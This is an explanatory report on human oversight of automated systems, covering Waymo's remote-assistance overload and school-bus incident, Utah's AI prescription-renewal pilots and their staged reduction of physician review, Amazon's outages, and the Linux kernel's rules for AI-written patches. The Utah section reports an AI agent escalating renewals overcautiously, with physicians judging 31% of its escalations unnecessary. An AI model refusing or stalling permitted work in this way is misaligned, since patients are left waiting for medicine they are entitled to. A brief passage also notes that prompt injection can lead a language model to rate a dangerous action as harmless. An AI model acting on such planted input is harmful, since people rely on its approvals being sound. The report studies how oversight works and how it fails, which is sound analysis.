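Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car.

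Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. But the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

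Waymo attributes the surge in requests to a confirmation check that it had introduced early on as a precaution and since outgrown. The check had worked in smaller power cuts. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the failure was in how Waymo managed its operations, not in the cars' software. Both explanations can be true, since someone at Waymo had to notice that a rule designed for a small fleet no longer suited a large one.

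Waymo has since made two main changes. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. An internal alert also goes off when questions about dead signals suddenly increase, so staff can react sooner than they did that evening, when almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. Waymo said at the March hearing that it had also begun to rank operational problems by priority, but it declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond.

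### Why staffing for the average fails

Suppose a small taxi company has 100 cars that each send one question an hour, or about 1.7 questions a minute in total. A worker needs a minute to answer each question, so five workers can answer five a minute, three times the average arrival rate. If the cars run into difficulties independently, only about one question in thirty has to wait for a free worker.

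Now the power fails in a district where 60 of the cars are driving. Each car reaches a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and asks for confirmation. The workers can release only five cars a minute, so at any moment about ten cars are moving and fifty are standing at junctions. Each car waits about ten minutes for every two it drives.

With ten workers, twenty cars would be moving and forty would be stopped. The company would need at least twenty workers to get rid of the queue, twelve times as many as its average workload requires, for an event that may happen once a year. It could instead tell the cars about the power cut. If they crossed nine out of ten dark signals without asking, they would send about three questions a minute, which the original five workers could handle.

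This is roughly what Waymo's regional marker should do. The workers were repeatedly answering much the same question, and one person can confirm the part common to all the cars, which is that the power is out. But a wrong answer then affects every car in the district, so marking a region deserves a more careful check than confirming a single crossing.

The queue is also harder to clear than the example suggests. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so one car might have to move before another could. Remote workers who handle each car separately may struggle to find the right order. Answering requests in order of arrival can also leave a car in front of an ambulance while workers help one on a quiet side street.

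The emergency services had their own escalation path, a Waymo hotline, but the same event overwhelmed it. The city called 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie quickly reached Waymo's leadership and asked it to take the cars off the road, but a city can hardly rely on its mayor's intervention whenever the hotline is overwhelmed.

The arrangements can work well for a single car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer in Austin who had to move a Waymo during a shooting. He got into the driver's seat in about 30 seconds and, with the company's help, drove the car into a garage. Waymo says the episode took less than three minutes. A firm that tests its escalation path one case at a time would get a similarly reassuring result but learn little about how the path performs when hundreds of cases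 arrive together.

### The school bus in Austin

Overload doesn't explain what happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has confirmed the main facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was driving towards a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, and Texas law required traffic to stop.

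The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't explain why the worker gave that answer. Markey's office asks whether the worker held a US driving licence, since Waymo requires only a local licence from its workers in the Philippines. But this worker was in Michigan, so overseas staffing was not the cause. Waymo had already announced a recall in December to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, after reports of its cars passing school buses. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case on 25 March.

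The software formally had the final decision because it could have rejected the worker's answer, but in practice the worker's "No" appears to have decided what the car did. The car had stopped, sent one question and moved off after the reply. Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the industry's assurance that vehicles ignore dangerous advice.

The car's ability to reject advice seems to protect much better against a bad path than against a wrong fact. The car can check a worker's proposed path against a cyclist it has detected. But if the car requests help because its software is uncertain whether a bus has its signals on, it may have little left to check the answer against. The NTSB has not published how the software weighed the reply, so the car might have driven on even without it.

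Koopman disputes Waymo's broader claim that its workers only advise. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a single remote input can make someone a driver. He suggests that while a Waymo waits for help, it might count for tens of seconds as a Level 2 vehicle, which a human driver must supervise, before it returns to Level 4, at which the car drives itself within set conditions. Whatever the legal answer, software can't own a decision in the sense of answering for its result. Waymo chose the question, the worker's training and the rule for acting on the reply, and it is a party to the NTSB's investigation.

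A better rule would treat the two possible errors differently, because a wrong "Yes" makes the car wait a minute behind a harmless bus, while a wrong "No" can kill a child. Waymo could let the car stay put on one worker's answer but require a second worker to agree before it passes. The second worker should probably look at the video without knowing the first one's answer, to keep their errors as independent as possible.

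### The parts of an escalation path

The two events suggest that a designer has to settle six things in advance: what triggers the request, who receives it, what evidence they get, how long they have, who replaces them and what happens if nobody answers. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* covers the same points for office and software agents.

| Part | Waymo | AWS guidance |
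|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The driving software meets an ambiguous situation | Fixed rules on the type of action, plus signals such as unusual frequency |
| Recipient | Any free worker certified for the request | One or more reviewers, depending on risk |
| Evidence | A question, live and recorded video, a 3D view | The proposed action, the agent's reasoning, data sources and possible consequences |
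| Time limit | At dark signals, cars waited until someone answered | A set limit for each approval |
| Substitute | Another centre takes over if one fails | A second reviewer or management |
| Safe default | The car pulls over if it loses its connection | Usually, the system blocks the action |

Waymo and AWS differ most in what triggers a request for human input. Waymo relies largely on the software recognising that a situation is ambiguous, so a car may never request help if its software has high confidence in a wrong interpretation. AWS wants fixed rules to decide which actions need approval, partly because prompt injection could lead a language model to rate a dangerous action as harmless. Fixed rules would not be enough for a car, because nobody can list every arrangement of traffic cones in advance. It would be safer to combine the two, letting the software request help whenever its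 confidence is low and using fixed rules to stop it from proceeding on weak evidence in a few situations, such as those involving school buses.

AWS warns that approvals with no time limit can cause an indefinite stall, and Waymo's cars came close to one in San Francisco. The cars had a fallback for a lost connection, but it didn't help when overloaded workers were slow to answer. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has a rule that covers both cases. It told Markey that its trucks must remain safe if a remote worker doesn't respond for any reason, and that a truck would then make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Aurora, 2026).

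Time limits and substitute reviewers don't solve the problem of many requests arriving at once. If every car passes its question to a second worker after 30 seconds, and both workers belong to the same overloaded pool, the second queue fills up too. AWS's second reviewer helps when the first is away, but much less when both have a hundred requests waiting.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar overload in software. When a service slows down, agents repeat their failed requests, and the repeats compete with new work just when capacity is short. Jarmak's remedies are to limit how much new work enters the system, retry at irregular intervals and reserve some capacity for recovery. For a taxi fleet, limiting new work means sending out fewer cars. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and will make fewer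 vehicles available if necessary. Reserving capacity could mean staffing a fire service hotline with people who do nothing else.

Jarmak also distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action. Waymo describes its workers' answers as advice, but a car that had requested confirmation at a dark traffic signal did not move until it got an answer. The check was therefore a gate for that car, and Waymo needed to staff it and limit its waiting time accordingly.

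### When stopping is not safe

Blocking is a sensible default for most office agents because a paused action usually leaves things as they were. If nobody approves a $500 refund by Friday, the shop still has the money, though the customer is annoyed. A car that stops at a junction, however, holds up the traffic behind it and can block an ambulance. Driving on risks a collision. Pulling over is often better than either, but the car needs a free space it can reach, and in gridlock there may be none.

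The right default for an unanswered question can differ even between two stops by the same car. In Austin, staying put was safe and the law required it. In San Francisco, the danger grew with every minute and every additional car. A single rule, such as "wait" or "proceed with caution", would have been wrong in one of the two cities.

Office agents can still produce the same surge of requests, for instance if unclear wording in a new returns policy makes an agent escalate every refund. But those refunds can wait while the returns manager clarifies the policy.

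Pausing can also be unsafe in office work. An agent that pauses halfway through moving customer records to a new system may leave some customers in neither system. Although delaying a suspicious bank transfer protects the account holder, delaying the command that blocks a stolen card gives the thief more time to use it. For actions like these, the designer has to work out what state a pause would leave behind, and either have the agent ask before it starts or give it a tested way to undo completed steps.

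## Utah's prescription pilots: relaxing review in stages

A firm that starts by checking everything an agent does will eventually want to check less. Utah has written that change into contracts with several health companies. In January 2026, Doctronic began a pilot in the state in which an AI agent decides whether to renew patients' prescriptions. Physicians approve every renewal at first. In the last of three phases, they will review only 5% to 10% of renewals, after the pharmacy has received them.

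Renewing a prescription normally requires a licensed professional. A 2024 law lets Utah suspend specific rules for a company for a limited time while the state studies the results. Utah's terms with Doctronic are in the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title.

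### One renewal, step by step

The agent may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The contract lists 192 eligible drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out injectable drugs.

Suppose a patient has run out of refills for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She proves her identity through an outside verification service and photographs the label on her pill bottle. The agent matches the name on the label to hers and reads the drug and dose. It then searches Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, for a newer prescription. If her doctor has since changed the dose, the agent must pass the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

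If the records agree, the agent asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue lab tests. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case.

The agent must escalate a case when it falls outside the guidelines, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be harming her. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician. If the agent can't identify the patient or read the label, it only gives her an email address for technical support, which prevents a wrong renewal but leaves her without her tablets.

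The agent has less information than a doctor with the patient's full record. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that dispensing data don't reliably show a recent kidney test or a diagnosis the patient fails to mention. The office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their health record or take a free video appointment, and that Doctronic record the reason if they decline. It chose not to require this, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

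### What the contract says about the three phases

In phase one, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, they review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but only after it has gone to the pharmacy. In phase three, they review 5% to 10% of all renewals each month, also after they have gone to the pharmacy, and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

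Two published accounts differ from the contract on these numbers. Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts the first threshold at 250 renewals for each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will check 10% of cases in phase two. The contract sets the first threshold at 250 patients across the whole pilot and begins sampling only in phase three. The drug list has nine classes, so Mondaq's threshold would total 2,250 renewals. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients soon return for a second or third prescription, so the contract's 250 patients may also produce considerably more than 250 renewals.

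The pilot was still in phase one around August 2026, the latest date for which its phase is known. Up to then, a physician had to authorise every renewal before a pharmacy received it. The twelve-month contract ended on 24 October 2026 unless the state used its option to extend it once, by up to a year.

The contract lists several measures, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no score that Doctronic must reach. A similar agreement with Legion, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions, does set minimum scores. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the rate at which physicians agree with Legion's system must exceed 98% for the first 250 requests and 99% for the next 1,000.

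### The first results

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The next table converts the percentages into counts for 1,000 requests.

| Agent's decision | Physicians' judgement | Out of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First physician wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
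| | Neither found renewal appropriate on the information given | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | Escalation warranted | 193 |
| | Escalation overcautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, reviewers wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then read those cases. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals.

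Neither outlet gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 200 requests, the margin of error would be about five percentage points for the 91% figure and about twelve for the 69% of escalations that physicians found warranted.

The 97% agreement rate is also weak evidence because the second physician read only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the second reading could raise the rate but never lower it. If two physicians each approved 80% of renewals at random, 96% of renewals would get at least one approval. A fairer test would also give a second physician some of the renewals that the first had approved, without revealing the first verdict.

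Some disagreement between doctors is normal, so the 9% isn't an error rate. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other. That makes the 91% more reassuring, but the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a symptom, they had little chance of noticing, and two reviewers could agree and both be wrong.

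The reviewers also work for Doctronic, which wants to reach the phases with less review. That incentive and approval fatigue could both raise their agreement rate. Utah has begun an independent evaluation, which could plant faulty renewals and measure how many the reviewers catch.

### Warranted and overcautious escalations

Physicians judged 31% of escalations to be overcautious, or nearly 9% of all requests. These false alarms take up physicians' time and may delay patients' medicine. In the data sheet that TechTarget quotes, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

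Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Simply lowering the threshold for renewal would be risky, because the system would probably approve some of the 193 warranted escalations along with the 87 overcautious ones. It would be safer to find out what the 87 have in common. If many of them come from one badly worded question about side effects, Doctronic can fix the question without changing the threshold.

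Either change would produce a system that physicians haven't yet reviewed. The contract provides for regular updates but doesn't restart the count of 250 patients after each one. In a commentary that TechTarget summarises, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted system with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. A sensible rule would require running a sample of old cases through each new version and returning to prior review if the decisions changed much.

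### Nolla's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which, unlike in Doctronic's, the agent issues first prescriptions. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The software then scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system, and that two Utah-licensed physicians review every prescription in the first stage.

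| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Review of everything before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review of everything after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Sample after issue | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

Nolla's first stage is shorter than Doctronic's, but its errors should usually do less harm. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using a cream. Doctronic's list includes drugs that prevent blood clots, where a wrong renewal could lead to serious bleeding. Nolla's more dangerous error is probably failing to exclude a patient who shouldn't get the drug, such as one who doesn't yet know she is pregnant. Reviewers who see the same photographs and answers may miss this too.

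Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, along with how often its system agrees with the physicians. The company claims more than 96% agreement in its own tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by Utah's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews, which should make them more independent than Doctronic's.

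### What 250 cases without a serious error can prove

Suppose phase one ends with 250 renewals and no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in 250 is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result, known as the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

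A rate of 1.2% would mean 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. The bound for Nolla's 100 patients is about 3%. Doctronic's bound would fall to 0.24% after one renewal for each of the 1,250 patients in its first two phases.

These figures assume that physicians recognise every serious error. If they miss some, the bound rises to roughly 1.2% divided by the share they catch. The experts who checked *EduPanel*'s ratings caught 44% of planted errors. At that detection rate, 250 renewals with no detected errors would be compatible with a serious error rate of up to about 2.7%.

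The average also hides differences between drugs. Five of the 192 drugs on Doctronic's list reduce clotting. If requests were spread evenly over the list, only six or seven of the first 250 would involve one of them, and six renewals without an error still leave an upper bound of almost 40% on the error rate. Phase one could therefore finish without an error and provide almost no evidence about some of the most dangerous drugs on the list. This problem would be much smaller if Mondaq's reading were correct and each class had 250 renewals.

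The state has addressed part of it with rules for particular drugs. In its May memorandum, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and having the agent ask patients on three of the clotting drugs about bleeding and planned operations before each refill. Any worrying answer would go to a physician. Patients would also have to see a physician at about day 90 and have current laboratory results on file. August AI, which received approval for its own renewal pilot in October, has a list of about 148 drugs ranked by risk and will start with the safer ones, as FOX 13 News reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The ranking makes it possible to relax review for one group of drugs at a time.

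### What a 10% sample finds

Once sampling begins, a fault can continue for months before a physician sees an example. Suppose Nolla's agent issues 300 prescriptions a month and a physician reads 30 of them. If a fault affects 1% of prescriptions, the chance that the sample contains at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

The physician would have to review about 300 sampled prescriptions, which would take ten months, to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. By then the agent would have issued around 30 faulty prescriptions. With a 5% sample, the minimum in Doctronic's contract, the chance of seeing the fault in a given month falls to 14%.

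A company with 3,000 prescriptions a month would find the same fault much faster, because its 10% sample would contain 300. How quickly physicians find a fault depends mainly on how many cases they read, and a fixed percentage gives them the fewest while the pilot is small, just after prior review has ended. A contract could instead require them to read 10% of cases or 300 cases a month, whichever is larger. A company with only 300 prescriptions a month would then need physicians to read all of them.

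In addition to sampling, phase three lets pharmacists and patients raise concerns, and Doctronic's contract provides for a language model to review every interaction. That model could find a 1% fault within days if it can detect the fault at all, but it might miss the same errors as the agent. Sampling can also be too slow, because a patient may have finished a 30-day supply of the wrong drug by the time a physician reads the previous month's sample.

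### Dodge's rule for going back to full inspection

Relaxing review is less dangerous if an error automatically restores it. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan of this kind in 1943 for factories with continuous production. An inspector checks every item until i items in a row are free of defects, then checks only a random share, f. If a sampled item is defective, the inspector immediately goes back to checking every item until another i in a row have passed.

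If a share p of items is defective and q = 1 − p, the average numbers of items that pass through each stage are:

full inspection: (1 − qⁱ) / (p × qⁱ)

sampling: 1 / (f × p)

The table applies the plan to prescriptions with i = 250 and f = 10% and compares it with a permanent 10% sample. Its figures assume that reviewers recognise every fault and correct it before the prescription goes out.

| True fault rate | Share reviewed under Dodge's plan | Faults released per 10,000, Dodge's plan | Faults released per 10,000, permanent 10% sample |
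|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | 9 | 9 |
| 1% | 58% | 42 | 90 |
| 5% | Almost 100% | Almost 0 | 450 |

Dodge's plan requires only slightly more review than permanent sampling when the agent is very reliable, and it keeps physicians reviewing nearly everything when the agent is unreliable. Nobody needs to know the fault rate in advance. If a new version of the agent raises the fault rate, the plan increases review, but only after the sample turns up a faulty case.

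Doctronic's contract has no such rule. The state can end the agreement at any time, demand a plan for correcting a breach, or amend the review process in writing. Officials could therefore restore prior review after a serious error, but the contract doesn't require it. The published accounts of Nolla's pilot likewise describe only steps towards less review. The 24-hour reports would help officials react quickly, but they would still have to decide to bring the physicians back.

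Moving to the next phase also depends on officials' judgement. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised that phase two would begin only after Doctronic had demonstrated "consistent safety" in phase one. Under the contract, the move depends only on the number of patients. August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human review, which is a clearer safeguard.

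A Dodge rule for prescriptions would need a careful definition of a defect. If every request for more information counted, at a rate of 9%, Doctronic would almost never get 250 clean renewals in a row. Doctronic already rates the risk of each disagreement on a published medical scale, which gives the state a better basis for the definition. After about three months, all the reported cases fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A moderate or serious fault could restore prior review for that class of drugs, while the other classes stayed on sampling.

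### The medical board's objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen argued similarly in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) raises another concern, that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check on their other health problems.

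The state replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. It argued mainly that the programme already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That addresses the objection only for phase one, but the board's concern applies mostly to phase three, when physicians will read at most 10% of renewals and the dispensing pharmacist will be the only health professional who sees the rest.

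The state's better argument is that ordinary practice often falls short of the board's description. In its May memorandum, the state notes that clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah's pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Patients who can't get a renewal may also stop taking their medicine. The office cites an estimate that links lapses in taking medicine, for any reason, to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to trouble getting prescriptions, but the pilot has not yet been shown to help.

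The office concedes that these comparisons aren't a complete defence. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Doctronic's pilot also covers long-term illness, where missing test results and gradual changes matter most. A fair comparison would be between the agent and what Utah's patients would otherwise get, including late renewals and no renewal at all. Phase one can't provide this because it compares the agent only with reviewers who read the agent's own notes.

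The board did gain some influence. The state formed a working group with it, began the outside evaluation and removed at least one drug from Doctronic's list (HealthDay reports two). Nolla met with the board before its pilot was approved.

### A physician's name on a prescription no physician wrote

When an agent issues a renewal by itself, the prescription still carries a clinician's name. Under Doctronic's contract, Utah's licensing division agrees not to discipline a provider whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber, if the provider has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, confirmed that its prescriptions will also carry the name of a clinician who didn't write them.

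The named prescriber is hardly a decision owner. She can't refuse a renewal she never sees, and she doesn't answer to the licensing division for it. A patient or pharmacist who reads her name could reasonably assume she made the decision, although pharmacists at least know that Doctronic's renewals come from an AI system.

The relief covers professional discipline and does not affect patients' right to sue. But Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the other two clauses to prescription renewals. It reasoned that the company was in effect exercising the clinical judgement for which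 doctors can face malpractice claims. The state's later presentation to the board lists changes that clarify liability in the terms.

That strengthens a patient's claim against the company but leaves the named physician's position uncertain. The contract neither protects her from a lawsuit nor makes her responsible for the agent's mistakes. A court might have to decide whether lending her name created a duty to the patient. It would be clearer for the prescription to name the company and a medical director who has the authority to stop the agent and answers for the rules it follows.

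## Amazon and the Linux kernel: who answers for agent-written code

In Utah's prescription pilots, the clinician named on a renewal may never see it, but software teams usually want someone who has read an agent's code to answer for it. In March 2026, news reports described a rule at Amazon that gave senior engineers this responsibility, though Amazon denies introducing the rule. The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, gives the responsibility to whoever submits the code.

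### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website within a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), published in Fortune. In one, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Amazon attributed that failure to "a software code deployment", according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

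Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, devoted the following Tuesday's operations meeting to the outages. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also acknowledged that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established", as quoted in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that the reference to generative AI was deleted before the meeting.

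Treadwell reportedly told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. According to CNBC, he wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site. The press also reported a 90-day safety programme.

Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting a user's error spread further than it should have. It said reports of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI were false. It also told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior colleague's sign-off.

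The two accounts of the outages conflict less than they seem to. Amazon counted outages from a single week, whereas the deleted reference concerned incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code. But "unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with Amazon's own description, in which the engineer acted on an AI tool's advice. That advice contributed to the failure, though it may not have been the root cause.

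The newspaper's account of the sign-off rule directly contradicts the denial. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or the newspaper may have misread his email. Later commentary has often ignored the denial. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, treats the extra senior reviews as an established fact.

### The reported rule as a design

Other firms might adopt such a rule whether or not Amazon did. The rule's main advantage is giving the decision to people who know the systems well. A senior engineer is more likely than a new hire to notice that advice comes from an old wiki page, or that a small change in one program will affect checkout, and is probably also more willing to refuse a colleague's work.

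However, the rule concentrates the review work on a few people. Suppose eight junior and mid-level engineers each produce ten AI-assisted changes a week, and two senior engineers share the reviews. At 20 minutes a change, each senior engineer spends more than 13 hours a week on reviews, a third of her working time. If the eight engineers double their output with AI, as developers did at the company in the study by He and colleagues, reviews take up two thirds of her time.

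Last Week in AWS, a commentary site, made a similar objection to an earlier proposal for compulsory peer review at Amazon, arguing that it would need the people the company had been laying off. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. The October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, though, so the total doesn't show whether the company was short of senior engineers.

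The rule also depends on knowing which changes involved AI. Engineers can avoid waiting for a signature by not disclosing that they used it, and even honest engineers may not know what counts as "AI-assisted". The engineer in the March incident took advice from an AI tool and may then have made the change by hand. If so, a rule that covers only AI-written code would have missed the one incident that Amazon connects with AI. A rule that also covers advice would apply to almost anyone who had asked a chatbot a question that day. Senior engineers would be exempt under either definition, though an outdated wiki can mislead them too.

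A firm could avoid these problems by basing the rule on the system being changed. Every change to checkout would then need review by a second person, whoever or whatever wrote it. Treadwell's "controlled friction" for critical systems seems closer to this idea. Amazon's diagnosis also suggests limiting how far one engineer's mistake can spread, which protects shoppers even when the reviewer misses the mistake.

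### What a Linux sign-off certifies

Kernel developers work for many companies or for none, so the project can't rely on job titles to decide who is responsible. A contributor sends a patch, meaning a proposed change, to a public mailing list and to the maintainer in charge of that part of the kernel. The patch includes a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name.

The line refers to a short legal statement called the Developer's Certificate of Origin. Android's *Sign your work* reproduces its text from the kernel's rules. By signing, a contributor certifies that she wrote the patch or otherwise has the right to pass it on under an open-source licence. The certificate covers only where the code came from, so a patch with a valid sign-off can still crash the machine.

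The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that AI agents must not add the Signed-off-by line because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. An agent can't hold rights in code, and nobody can sue it over a false declaration. The human submitter must therefore review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the kernel's licence and add her own sign-off. She also takes full responsibility for the contribution, including whether the patch works, which the certificate doesn't cover.

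The licensing duty is the hardest of these to fulfil, because the submitter accepts responsibility for something she can barely check. She can read and test the code, but she can't search the model's training data and may not recognise a passage the model has copied from a program with an incompatible licence.

The ban on agents' signatures is also difficult to enforce. A sign-off is ordinary text that an agent can type as easily as a person can, so a maintainer who sees the line can't tell whether a person added it. The line does give him a named person to question, and he can treat that person's future patches with more suspicion if this one turns out badly.

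### One patch, from agent to maintainer

Suppose a developer asks an agent to look for bugs in the driver for a network card. Under the kernel's rules, the agent must first try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, unless the bug is trivial. If the bug turns out not to be real, the agent stops. Otherwise it writes a fix, builds and tests it, and drops any version that doesn't work. It then describes the problem and the solution, identifies the responsible maintainers and lists whatever it could not test, but it must never send anything itself.

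The developer decides whether the patch goes any further. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, she should understand everything she submits and be able to defend it. If she can't, she shouldn't send it. Otherwise, she adds her sign-off and posts the patch to the mailing list.

Other developers may then point out faults, or add a "Reviewed-by" line if they are satisfied. Bots review patches too. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and a plan to run several leading AI models on each patch to filter out false problems reported by a single model. A favourable review from a person or a bot does not put the patch into the kernel.

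The maintainer makes that decision. He may handle the patch like any other, ask for more tests, give it low priority or reject it. He can also ask the developer to explain how the code works and, if she can't defend it, refuse the patch without reviewing it in detail. If he accepts it, he adds his sign-off and later asks Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, to include it in the main version of the kernel, which Torvalds can still refuse to do.

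A patch from July 2026 shows the resulting record. In *coding-assistants*, Brauner (2026) proposed a change to the kernel's documentation and signed it as the author. The patch lists three other developers as reviewers. The last signature belongs to Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation and accepted the change. Anyone can look up years later who wrote, reviewed and accepted it.

### The "Assisted-by" tag

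Brauner's patch concerned the disclosure of AI use. The kernel's policy on AI assistants first shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The policy asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version. Brauner replaced these details with "LLM" (large language model) because he thought naming products advertised them for free and gave maintainers little information.

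Three months later, on 8 October, about 30 leading kernel developers met in Prague and agreed to drop the tag altogether, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), which draws on a report by the kernel news site LWN. By early November, the requirement was gone from the published documentation.

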